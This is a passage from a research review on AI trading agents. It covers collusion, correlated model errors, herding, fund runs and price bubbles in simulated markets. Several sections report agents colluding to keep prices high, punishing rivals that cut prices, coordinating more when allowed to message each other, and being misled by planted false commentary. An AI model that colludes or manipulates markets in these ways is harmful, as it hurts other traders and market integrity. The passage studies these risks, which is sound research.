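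The followers don't need to look at prices. If people post more cheerfully when a share rises, an agent that trades on the mood of posts is indirectly following the price, and its buying is part of g. A manipulator that can also post, like Byrd's learner, can target such followers directly with its posts.

AI agents may well be among the followers. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), Ouyang and Sui simulated asset markets with LLM agents as traders and found that the agents extrapolated from past prices, giving the most weight to recent ones. The planning learners rely on followers doing this. But followers lose money to the scheme each time, so in a real market they might change their strategy or run out of funds.

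### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Goldstein argues that findings from experiments on AI agents carry over to real markets better than findings from experiments on people. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in a real market, whereas AI agents "do not know the difference between the two", which Goldstein says makes the results "quite credible" for real markets. In slides on the same research, Goldstein (2026) made the milder claim that such experiments are "less subject" to this concern.

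The argument addresses one reason an experiment might mislead. A Q-learner has information only about its states, actions and rewards, so it can't act differently because someone is watching. But a result can also fail to carry over because the real market rewards different behavior, which a learner will pick up even if it can't tell the two markets apart. The outcome is sensitive to market conditions even in Dou and colleagues' own simulations, where the type of collusion changes with the amount of noise and punishment disappears when learners can't observe the last price.

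Even the narrow version of the argument is doubtful for LLM agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash reacted very differently to a famous hoax after Wang and Saxena changed one name in it. An LLM's training data also includes textbooks about cartels, so it might recognize a simple pricing experiment and behave as the textbooks describe.

Training time is another obstacle. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If a period lasted one second, 20 million would take more than three years of American trading hours, and 50 billion over 8,000. Yang (2025), discussing the paper in the workshop slides *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether anyone would train for so long when real conditions keep changing and observations are limited.

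A firm could instead train its agent in a simulator. The agent would then learn how simulated rivals respond, but a punishment strategy works only if real rivals respond the same way. Over-pruning transfers more easily because it doesn't require rivals to cooperate. An agent that learned in simulation to avoid large orders would still avoid them in live trading.

It is less clear whether the learners' simplicity makes these results overstate or understate the risk. Dou and colleagues deliberately gave their learners little information, and report that a longer memory of prices and orders strengthened collusion through punishment. But better learning weakens over-pruning. Tran and Yu found that the bias disappeared when a learner also updated its ratings of actions it hadn't taken. Yang adds that over-cautious learners aren't always bad for stability. In Yang's simulations of currency crises,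 Q-learning speculators attacked a currency less often and so avoided setting off the crisis.

The standard simulations also used identical algorithms. Dou and colleagues found that substantial collusion persisted when two learners had learning rates as far apart as 0.001 and 0.1, but both were still Q-learners with the same information and goal.

Goldstein points out that real trading data can't yet show whether algorithms collude, because researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. Ren and colleagues found few studies that observed agents trading together in a live market. The closest field evidence comes from shops and petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised margins at German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted them. This suggests that something like algorithmic collusion can happen outside a simulation,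 and that a single competitor without an algorithm may prevent it.

### Varied algorithms and language models

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much collusion survives when agents differ. The agents set product prices rather than trading, and most ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were instructed to maximize long-term profit, while "impatient" ones optimized only for the present.

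| Competitors | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| Two impatient LLM agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with full price data, one with less | 7% |
| An LLM agent and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| An LLM agent and a Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
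| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |

Most differences between agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Adding a third competitor didn't weaken collusion either, and prices were higher than with two competitors. A market with many kinds of agents would probably be safer than the two-learner simulations suggest, though replacing one language model with a smaller one may not add the kind of variety that weakens collusion.

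High prices or small orders from LLM agents don't prove that they are colluding. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in their trading market. In one setting, its profits were 15% above the competitive level, slightly more than a cartel's. The model had learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value given in its prompt. It did the same when it traded alone, and it ignored a rival that cheated. In a market with half as much noise trading, the same rule would make its orders about 41% larger than competitive ones, whereas collusion would make them smaller.

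Training could also produce real enforcement, but not reliably. In a pricing market, the same model learned to match price cuts by training against a rival that kept undercutting it. In four of nine training runs, copies of the resulting agent kept prices high and made large price cuts unprofitable for each other. The model rarely tried the costlier price war that would have deterred the original rival, so it learned to start one only when the researchers forced such wars into the training.

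Models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train rarely punished rivals. Of the nine in the pricing market, only GPT-5.2 did, and its prices were cartel-like in just two of eight sessions. Several others wrote about price wars but never started them. In the trading market, GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive level.

Poor trading by LLM agents can also look like collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested LLM traders in a classic auction experiment in which human traders reliably reach the competitive price. The models never fully reached it, even without colluding, so a price above that level is weak evidence that LLM agents are colluding.

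In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), LLM sellers colluded significantly more when they could message one another. Pressure to make more profit also increased collusion, while regulatory oversight reduced it. Trading agents that read and answer one another's posts would also have a way to communicate, even though nobody built it for collusion.

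## Whether agents act alike, and when that is dangerous

Agents can make the same trade at the same time simply because they have the same information and respond to it in the same way. Unlike colluding traders, they don't profit from one another's restraint. This correlated behavior can help a market. If many agents notice that a share is underpriced and buy it, its price corrects sooner. But if they all make the same mistake, none of them takes the other side of the trade.

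### Four reasons for the same trade

An observer who sees a hundred agents sell the same share within a minute can't tell why they did it. There are at least four possible reasons, shown here with invented examples:

| Reason | Example | What would make the agents differ |
|---|---|---|
| Herding | An agent's own analysis favors keeping a share, but it sells because other traders are selling | Hiding the other traders' orders |
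| The same news | A drug fails its trial, and each agent reads the announcement and sells without looking at anyone's orders | Giving them different news |
| A shared model | A company reports a one-off cost, and agents built on one LLM misread it as a lasting loss and sell, while agents built on another LLM don't | Replacing the model in some of the agents |
| A run for the exit | An agent considers a fund's bonds sound but withdraws its money, because those who stay bear the cost of other investors' withdrawals | Charging that cost to those who leave |

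*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) uses the word "herding" only for cases where traders disregard their own information to follow the market. It distinguishes this from "spurious" herding, in which many traders' private information happens to coincide.

Herding can be sensible, because earlier orders may reveal what other traders know. Hansen and Lee give the example of a run on an insolvent bank, in which people who follow the first to withdraw protect their savings. They contrast this with the 2021 craze for GameStop shares, when small investors followed a social trend instead of valuing the company. Even sensible herding can hurt others, since each copied sale pushes the price down further.

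Several of these reasons can apply at once. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors read the same news about its losses, and each also had reason to withdraw money before the others did. Agents that run on the same model may also get similar instructions from their owners. Ren and colleagues describe a simulation in which similar prompts led LLM traders to behave alike. Xia and colleagues warn of simultaneous stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a chosen level. If similar agents choose similar levels, one fall could set off many sales, even if no agent is watching the others.

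### Why shared errors don't average out

Suppose that N agents each estimate what a share is worth. Their errors average zero and have variance σ², which is the average squared error. Any two agents' errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the group's average error is

(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]

The first term in the brackets adds up the N agents' own variances. The second adds ρσ² for each way of pairing one agent with another, counting both orders. Simplifying gives

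(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows, but the second part stays the same, so adding agents can't reduce the total below it.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated both numbers for a group of LLMs making trading decisions. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Ten such models average to

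0.011/10 + 0.010 ≈ 0.011

while ten independent models would reach about 0.002. A thousand of the correlated models would still be at 0.010. However many there are, they are worth only about two independent ones, because 0.021/0.010 is 2.1.

This matters for prices because a price responds to net buying. If agents' errors are independent, one agent's mistaken purchase often offsets another's mistaken sale, and the price hardly moves. Few of these trades cancel out when agents share an error, because they are all buying or all selling.

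Agents that act alike can also raise the feedback gain, which is the further price change that a 1% price change sets off. If half the agents buy after a price rise and the other half sell, their orders roughly cancel and add little to the gain. If they all buy, their orders add to those of the human audience. The variance formula omits this effect because it takes the agents' errors as given, but in a feedback loop those errors may depend on the latest price.

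### Better models and more similar mistakes

In the first of their three experiments, Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its trades. They then removed the part of the trades that the gap could explain and calculated how closely the remainders matched between each pair of models.

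Pairs of models with higher average ability were more alike. The researchers regressed similarity on the pair's average ability and on whether the same company made both models. The regression explained 48% of the variation in similarity when they measured ability by user ratings and 58% when they used an exam-like test. Ability was a significant predictor both times, but a shared company was not.

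This is suggestive, but the sample is small. Seven models make 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could shift much of the result, and the usual tests overstate its significance. The finding about companies is weaker still, because the paper lists two models from each of four companies, and any seven of those eight include only three same-company pairs.

After the researchers remove the response to the gap, the rest of a trade still includes any response to the trend or to analysts' opinions. Those responses might be reasonable, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, so the remainder isn't necessarily a mistake. Weaker models may also respond more erratically, which would lower their correlation with everything. The floor is ρσ², the correlation times the variance, so it rises with ability only if the correlation grows faster than the variance shrinks. The experiment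 shows that the correlation grows with ability, but not that the floor rises.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, offer a possible cause. Most commercial LLMs go through preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it to favor the kind that people, or another model standing in for them, preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 from before and after this step. They asked each version questions with one right and one wrong answer, and measured how strongly separate runs of it tended to fail on the same questions:

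| Size of model | Error correlation, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% |

The larger model shows how a more accurate agent can raise the floor. For answers that are either right or wrong, an error rate of p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the improvement in accuracy lowered the variance from about 0.218 to 0.171. But the correlation rose enough that the floor, which is the variance multiplied by the correlation, went from about 0.10 before preference training to 0.13 after it. A large group of the trained agents would make fewer mistakes, but more of the agents would tend to make the same mistake together.

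Begin and colleagues also let ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against one another in a simulated prediction market, where the price of a bet reflects the group's estimate of its chances. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The market's favorite was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a single agent. Markets with forty agents did no better than markets with five.

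The models were answering quiz questions about popular misconceptions, not trading. Models trained on the same web pages would share some of those errors even without preference training. The correlation between copies of a model also depends on how much randomness the developer allows. It fell from 0.85 at a low setting to 0.54 at a high one, and it was about 0.40 across different model families.

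Later training can also make related models less alike. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) compared Llama 3.1-70B with Hermes 3.1, which was trained further from the same base model. Their stated preferences over 15 outcomes correlated at only 0.05, while Llama's correlated at 0.60 with those of DeepSeek, which shares none of Llama's weights. Stated preferences aren't trades, but the result suggests that whether two models share an ancestor is not a reliable guide to whether agents built on them will act alike.

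*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that when GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about real events, their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people, a range that comes from earlier research and may not be comparable. The 0.77 also overstates how alike the models' judgment is, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

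Spiro also tested whether these errors had spread to human forecasters after the release of ChatGPT and found no statistically detectable effect. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### Evidence that agents steady markets

Models that make similar mistakes do not necessarily follow one another. Hansen and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, tested for herding directly in the latest version of their paper. They repeated Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino's 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London, with four LLMs in place of the people.

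An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and starts at a price of 50. Every trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see all earlier trades. A computer picks one trader at a time to buy, sell or do nothing, and a market maker adjusts the price after each trade. The experiment has two versions:

- In the first, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal. The price takes full account of earlier trades, so a trader always does best by following their own signal.
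- In the second, the market maker thinks there is only a 14% chance that a given trader has one. The price therefore reacts too little, and following the crowd can pay.

In one case from the second version, a trader with a bad signal should still have followed the earlier buyers. There had been four purchases, one sale and one turn without a trade. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 7/3 (70% divided by 30%), and each sale divides them by the same number, so three net purchases raise the odds from even to about 12.7 to 1. The trader's bad signal lowers them to 5.4 to 1, which makes the asset worth about 84, or 83 after allowing for a few traders who act at random. That is well above the price of 62. Claude 3.7 left the earlier trades out of its calculation, valued the asset at 30 and chose to sell.

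Across all decisions, the professionals and the LLMs behaved as follows:

| Decision | Professionals, first version | LLMs, first version | Professionals, second version | LLMs, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal and didn't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Ignored the signal and traded with the crowd | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
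| Ignored the signal and traded against the crowd | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| Other, mostly not trading | 21% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee estimated the human figures for trading with and against the crowd, because the original study didn't report them in this form. But the LLMs' figure for trading with the crowd is zero in both versions. The LLMs didn't herd even when the instructions told them to act like a typical human driven partly by greed and fear. Changing the randomness setting made little difference. Making each unit of play money worth £1 million, or running more sessions, produced herding in less than half a percent of decisions.

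Hansen and Lee then simulated 100 rounds of trading by traders who behaved like the LLMs or the professionals. When all the traders behaved like the LLMs, prices converged quickly to the asset's value. In the first version, prices also converged quickly when half the traders behaved like the professionals, but took longer when all of them did. If real agents behave like these LLMs, replacing some human traders with agents could make bubbles driven by imitation less likely.

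In the second version, the LLMs herded in 47% of decisions when the prompt told them when herding would be profitable. Their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units, so a firm that trains agents for profit may well teach them to herd. In the simulation, these informed herders brought the typical price to its true value faster than anyone else. But occasionally the first few signals were wrong and the herd followed them, so the average error never reached zero. After 100 rounds, three quarters of the simulated markets were within 0.13 of the true value, while the worst was off by 99.99, almost the largest error possible.

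The colors of the signals also affected the agents' decisions. The original signals were white for good news and blue for bad. When the colors were changed to red for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell to 51%. Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time, and Llama 3 sometimes followed the crowd. The more advanced Claude 3.7 behaved as before, so the problem may fade as models improve.

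The LLMs acted independently largely because they paid little attention to what other traders' orders revealed, even though herding would have been the more profitable choice in 37% of their decisions in the second version. This protected the market from cascades, but better reasoning might remove that protection, and the four models are already old by the standards of late 2026. Agents that ignore orders may also still be swayed by text, as the models that copied analysts' ratings were.

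Ross and colleagues' second experiment supports the view that agents can steady a whole market. They simulated 100 rounds of trading in a share whose fundamental value jumped from 100 to 120 in round 33 and fell to 90 in round 66. Some traders were LLM agents, which received an imprecise estimate of that value, and the rest were noise traders. The price tracked the fundamental value more closely as the researchers replaced more noise traders with agents. This held for all three models, with five runs for each setting.

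When agents made up the whole population, the average gap between price and value was smaller the more aggressively they traded against mispricing. The gap was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the most aggressive model, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the most cautious and the most capable of the three.

Noise traders are easy to beat because their orders don't pull the price towards value, while the agents received an estimate of that value every round. LLM agents look worse when compared with people, as in the auctions of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, where the model families also differed substantially from one another. Ross and colleagues also mention that their agents improved prices on average but amplified the worst moments of instability, though they give no figures for this.

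### The same market with false commentary

The third experiment used the same market but changed what the agents read. In every round, each agent received eight comments, all claiming that the agent's estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. In a comparison condition, the comments were a mix of ordinary remarks with no consistent direction.

With the ordinary remarks, the price still tracked value better than it did with noise traders alone, and every order pushed it towards value. With the false commentary, each increase in the agents' share made the price track value less closely. When agents were the only traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price towards value, so Sonnet did worse than chance.

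The large error in this experiment is less surprising than it looks, because the commentary instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate rather than just expressing a gloomy view. An agent that obeyed would value a share worth $120 at about $92 to $96 and sell at any higher price. Much of the measured damage therefore follows directly from obeying the instruction. The test was also severe, since the falsehood never faded and no agent had a second source. Each setting had only three runs.

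The agents' errors matched because they all read the same text, so the experiment also does not show that similarity between the models caused the damage. All three models were misled when tested separately, so a mixture of them would probably have gone wrong too. To prove that greater capability makes this worse, researchers would need to test many models of different ability in the same market. The experiment does show that the agents did not steady the price on their own, but pushed it towards whatever estimate they accepted.

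### Leaving a fund before others do

Investors can also rush to sell while correctly believing that an asset is sound. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied this in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper, using a simulated investment fund with 50 investors who hold one share each. Thirty can withdraw their money early (redeem), and the other 20 always stay.

An investor who redeems gets 1. To raise that 1 in a hurry, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25, and the investors who stay bear the difference. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays gets

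2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

Here θ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how well the fund's investments will do. The fraction is what remains for each investor who stays. When θ is 0.6, the payoffs are:

| Other investors who redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

The investors who can redeem all do better if they all stay. But an investor who expects more than 20 others to redeem should redeem too, even knowing for certain that the fund's investments are good. With these numbers, redeeming is always best when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always best when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, the fund survives if everyone trusts it and suffers a run if everyone expects one.

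Anand and colleagues put two kinds of agent in the investors' place. The first kind, Q-learners, learned from their own payoffs over 500,000 rounds. They all came to redeem when θ was below about 0.56 and stay when it was above. This is the best rule for an investor who expects each of the others to decide by tossing a coin.

The researchers then made the fund risky. It paid its full return with probability θ and otherwise defaulted, leaving investors who had stayed with nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, so an investor who cared only about averages would make the same choices. The Q-learners instead kept redeeming at values of θ up to about 0.85, which is well into the range where staying is best whatever the others do.

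They did this because they learned from each payoff as it happened. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a learner correctly values staying at 1.6. A default pays zero, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each one cuts the estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row bring it to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The learner then redeems and collects no more evidence about staying, except through rare experiments. Economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. As more learners leave, staying pays less for the rest.

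This is the same process as the over-pruning in Dou and colleagues' trading simulations, but giving up on staying lowers everyone's profits, whereas giving up on large orders raised them. A slower learning rate delayed the run without removing its cause. Smaller losses in a default substantially reduced the unnecessary withdrawals.

The second kind of agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, an LLM that writes out its reasoning. These agents based their decisions on a description of the fund, with no experience to learn from. Default risk barely affected their decisions because they compared average payoffs. When θ was below 0.5 or above 0.77, they all made the right choice.

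In between, the agents disagreed. All 30 used the same model with identical prompts, and Anand and colleagues had set its randomness to zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs of the model still led the agents to reason differently. Some stayed because they expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Others redeemed because they expected the rest to play safe, or assumed that each was equally likely to stay or go, which caused a partial run on the fund. Sharing a model therefore doesn't guarantee the same action when a problem has several defensible answers.

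The agents reasoned more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ instead of the true value. They all adopted the same kind of rule, redeeming if the reading fell below a threshold, and their withdrawals closely matched what economic theory predicts. More agents stayed when the prompt described an abstract choice without mentioning a fund or investors. A company that supplies the same prompt to many customers could therefore unintentionally make a run more or less likely.

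The study used one LLM and one type of Q-learner, and never tested them together. It also gave the investors no way to watch withdrawals as they happened or to read what others were posting. Either kind of information could give LLM agents the shared expectation they lacked in the study. If a thousand posts said that everyone was leaving, each agent would have a reason to leave, so even a false report of a run could start one.

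### Whether the shared information is right

Hansen and Lee's agents had different information from those of Ross and colleagues, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. Each trader in Hansen and Lee's experiment had an independent signal that was right 70% of the time. If 11 such traders each vote according to their own signal, the majority is wrong in about 8% of cases, and with 101 traders it is wrong less than once in 10,000. If they all act on a single signal of the same quality, they are wrong in 30% of cases, however many of them there are. Hansen and Lee themselves note that traders' signals could become more alike if they use AI to interpret the news.

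A shared signal can still improve a market. Suppose a price would be off by 10% without the agents, and they trade until it matches their shared estimate. If that estimate is off by 4%, they bring the price closer to the asset's value, but if it is off by 22%, roughly as in the false-commentary experiment, they push the price further away. More agents, or more money behind them, would strengthen the effect in either case.

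Similar agents can also all be right to doubt the same false information. When every agent in Wang and Saxena's simulation used GPT-5.6 Luna, they all ignored the false 2013 tweet and no crash followed. A better model may therefore be safer even if it is more similar to its peers, as long as it is better at judging which information to trust.

Checking posts against other information is easiest for the shares of a large company, which publishes accounts and can deny a rumor, and hardest for a memecoin, where posts are most of the available information. A hundred posts making the same claim may all come from one, so an agent that counts each as independent evidence will be far too confident. Posts also respond to the price. If agents buy because of an exaggerated post and the rising price prompts more enthusiastic posts, the agents' shared error grows. Ross and colleagues kept their false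 commentary fixed throughout the experiment, so it did not include this feedback.

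## Why the joint outcome is hard to predict

In Ross and colleagues' experiments, the same agents steadied or distorted a price depending on the comments they read. Predicting how agents will affect a real market is hard for several other reasons, some of which would remain even if every agent had passed a thorough test.

### Steady alone, unpredictable together

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 LLMs in a simple market that economists had first run with people. For 50 rounds, six agents each forecast the next price, and they earn more the closer they get. A program sets the price from their forecasts, because investors who expect a higher price will buy more:

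price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend per round and the 1.05 reflects a 5% interest rate. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's fundamental value.

When all six agents ran on the same model, 14 of the 15 models were consistent from run to run, either always forming a bubble or never forming one. (The researchers counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.) They then put six different models into one market. Two of these had always formed bubbles, two had avoided bubbles but made biased forecasts, and two had forecast 60 or very close to it. The researchers ran this market 50 times and changed only the random seed:

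| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| No bubble, price close to 60 | 30% |
| No bubble, but a volatile price | 18% |
| Bubble, mostly in the first half | 30% |
| Calm first half, then a bubble | 12% |
| Bubble, with volatility throughout | 10% |

Bubbles formed in about half the runs that mixed the models, although only two of the six models formed them on their own. Testing the models one at a time would not have revealed this, and a few tests of the mixture might not have either, since three runs in a row would all be free of bubbles 11% of the time. A quiet start was little reassurance, because roughly a fifth of the markets with no bubble in the first half formed one later.

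A market can still be predictable when its agents run on different models. When five agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and the sixth ran on a different model, a bubble formed every time.

### One agent in six can tip the market

Suppose that each agent in this market expects the gap between price and fundamental value to be *a* times the last gap it saw. The price formula then gives

new gap = (a/1.05) × old gap

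where *a* is the average across the six agents. If *a* is 1, a gap of 10 shrinks to 0.9 after 50 rounds. If *a* is 1.1, the gap grows to about 102. Replacing just one agent, whose own figure is 1, with another whose figure is 1.6 is enough to raise the average from 1 to 1.1. Real LLMs don't follow such a neat rule, but the example shows how little needs to change.

The threshold here is 1.05, and in the loop of prices and posts it is a feedback gain of 1. In both cases, a forecaster may need a more precise measurement than anyone can make. For example, Zhao's estimate of the gain for SK Hynix fell within the estimated range of the threshold for lasting price swings, so the market could have been on either side of that threshold.

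Settings that look trivial can change the outcome. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) describes a similar forecasting market with GPT-4 agents. The agents always saw the full price history, but the researchers varied how many of its own earlier answers, including the reasoning, each agent could reread. The price settled quickly when agents could reread three answers but failed to settle when they could reread only one. Saxena and colleagues found that this setting did not affect their own results, so a setting that determines the outcome in one market may not matter in another.

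### Agents that adapt, and forecasts they can read

An agent's behavior among copies of itself may be a poor guide to its behavior among different models. In a market of six Gemini-3-Flash agents, every agent forecast exactly 60 in every round. When Saxena and colleagues put one such agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it soon stopped forecasting 60 because the price was different and its forecasts were earning little. It began predicting the others' forecasts and basing its own on them. GPT-5 Mini also abandoned 60 in the same position, but more cautiously, at first blending the fundamental value with the recent trend.

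The two adaptations had different effects on the market:

| Market | Rounds for the bubble to reach its peak | Rounds for the price to halve after the peak | Sixth agent's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 | – |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 | 320 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 | 536 |

Gemini earned more than GPT-5 Mini and made the bubbles sharper, while GPT-5 Mini slowed them down. A firm choosing between the two models based on profit would have picked Gemini, even though it made the market more volatile.

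Agents can also react to forecasts about themselves. Suppose a central bank publishes a simulation in which a share crashes once its price passes $100. Agents that read the report might sell at $95, so the price would never reach $100. The forecast would look wrong even if it had been right about the market before publication.

Agents can also pick up research from their training data. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the formula that set the price in Saxena and colleagues' market, although its instructions did not include it. When the researchers asked, it could also identify the original experiment, published in 2008. It had more information about how the market worked than the Qwen agents did and used it to earn more, though it did not simply repeat the old results.

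### Hidden models and settings

To simulate a real market, researchers would need to know which agents trade in it. As Goldstein pointed out about collusion, they can't tell from trading data who uses which algorithm, and a firm has good commercial reasons not to tell competitors which one it uses.

Without that information, researchers would have to test every plausible mixture of agents. Six agents drawn from 15 models can make 38,760 different mixtures, and running each one 50 times would take nearly two million simulations. A real market has far more traders, each with its own instructions and amount of money.

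To predict the joint outcome, an outsider would need to know each agent's settings and prompt as well as its model, and hear about every change. Qwen3-14B, for example, formed bubbles when it reasoned step by step before answering, but not when Saxena and colleagues switched that reasoning off and left everything else the same.

### No theory that picks the outcome

Economists often predict a market by looking for an equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. The standard version assumes rational expectations, meaning that traders know how the market works and their forecasts are right on average. Even in Saxena and colleagues' simple market, this doesn't produce a single prediction. The price may stay at 60, but it may also follow

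price in round t = 60 + c × 1.05ᵗ

for any positive c. In this "rational bubble", the gap grows by 5% each round, just enough to compensate holders for the interest they could have earned elsewhere. The theory does not determine c.

Most of the LLMs fit none of these solutions. For seven models that formed no bubbles, a standard statistical test showed bias in the forecasts of at least 79% of the agents. Of the five models that formed bubbles, four usually produced gaps that grew faster than 5% a round. Gemini-3-Flash fitted the theory perfectly among copies of itself but not among the Qwen agents. A trader with rational expectations would have earned close to the maximum of 1,300 per round among the Qwen agents.

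No existing theory predicts prices from a list of models, prompts and market rules. There are theories of traders who learn, such as heuristic switching models, in which traders move between simple forecasting rules according to which has worked best lately. Saxena and colleagues note that their adapting agents did something similar. But the modeller has to specify the rules and how readily traders switch, and Gemini and GPT-5 Mini switched in different ways under the same conditions.

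### Two studies of almost the same market

The remaining method is simulation, and simulations have given conflicting results about price bubbles. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Trading* that LLMs generally priced an asset near its fundamental value and had only a muted tendency to form bubbles. Ouyang and Sui found that the price in their LLM markets rose, on average, above fundamental value and then fell back, as it does in experiments with people.

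The two studies used nearly the same market. Each agent starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. Cash earns 5% interest per round and each share pays a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal chances. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14, which is also its fundamental value throughout. Henning and colleagues ran the market for 30 rounds, and Ouyang and Sui for 20 after some practice. Most of the markets below had 20 traders using the same model. The distances are square roots of the published average squared errors:

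| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 | Study |
|---|---|---|
| People, average price path | 20.7 | Henning and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | Ouyang and Sui |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | Ouyang and Sui |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 | Ouyang and Sui |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Henning and colleagues |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Henning and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Henning and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Henning and colleagues |
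| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 | Ouyang and Sui |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | Ouyang and Sui |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 | Ouyang and Sui |

The choice of models could explain much of the disagreement, because both studies found some models that priced the asset almost perfectly and others that didn't. The two conclusions are also closer than they sound. Even Llama 3.1's large errors were about half those of the people in Henning and colleagues' experiment, so a bubble that looks severe compared with the fundamental value of 14 can look muted compared with a human one. A model's maker was not a reliable guide to its pricing accuracy, since Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 come from the same company and ended up near opposite ends of the table.

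Market rules also affect the outcome. Traders in these two studies had limited cash, could not borrow, and knew that their shares would be worth 14 at the end. Saxena and colleagues' market had no budget limit and no final buyback, and the worst bubbles reached about 15 times fundamental value. The direction of the feedback can also change the result. In some of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' markets, higher forecasts lowered the price, as when farmers who expect high prices plant more. GPT-3.5 agents took about 25 rounds to settle in those markets, but kept fluctuating in the markets where higher forecasts raised the price.

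Ouyang and Sui also used prompts to make bubbles larger, by encouraging agents to chase rising prices, and smaller, by telling them to concentrate on fundamental value. They suggest that regulators could require the second kind of prompt. Agents can follow it easily in a market where they can all calculate that a share is worth 14, but much less easily where nobody agrees on what an asset is worth.

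Markets that mix different models are the hardest to judge from these studies. Henning and colleagues ran only three markets with all six of their models, and one of those markets formed a bubble. Ouyang and Sui paired models. Some pairs mispriced the asset less than the more bubble-prone model did alone, while others mispriced it about as much.

### Beliefs that spread through a forum

Unlike these markets, *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets agents read one another's posts, on a forum added to a simulated Chinese stock market. The agents run on GPT-4o, have profiles based on real investors, and trade through five months of 2023 using real news from that period. Each day an agent reads posts, looks up information, updates its beliefs, trades, and may post its own views. It sees posts from agents that trade similar things, ranked by a score that rises with net upvotes (upvotes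 minus downvotes) and falls with age. A post about two hours old with 9 net upvotes ranks above a day-old post with 99.

To test the effect of rumors, the researchers replaced some of the news with alarming false stories and sent them to the best-connected agents. The ratio of selling to buying rose from 0.50 to 1.00, agents became more pessimistic, and prices fell sharply. In the ordinary runs, beliefs and prices rose and fell together.

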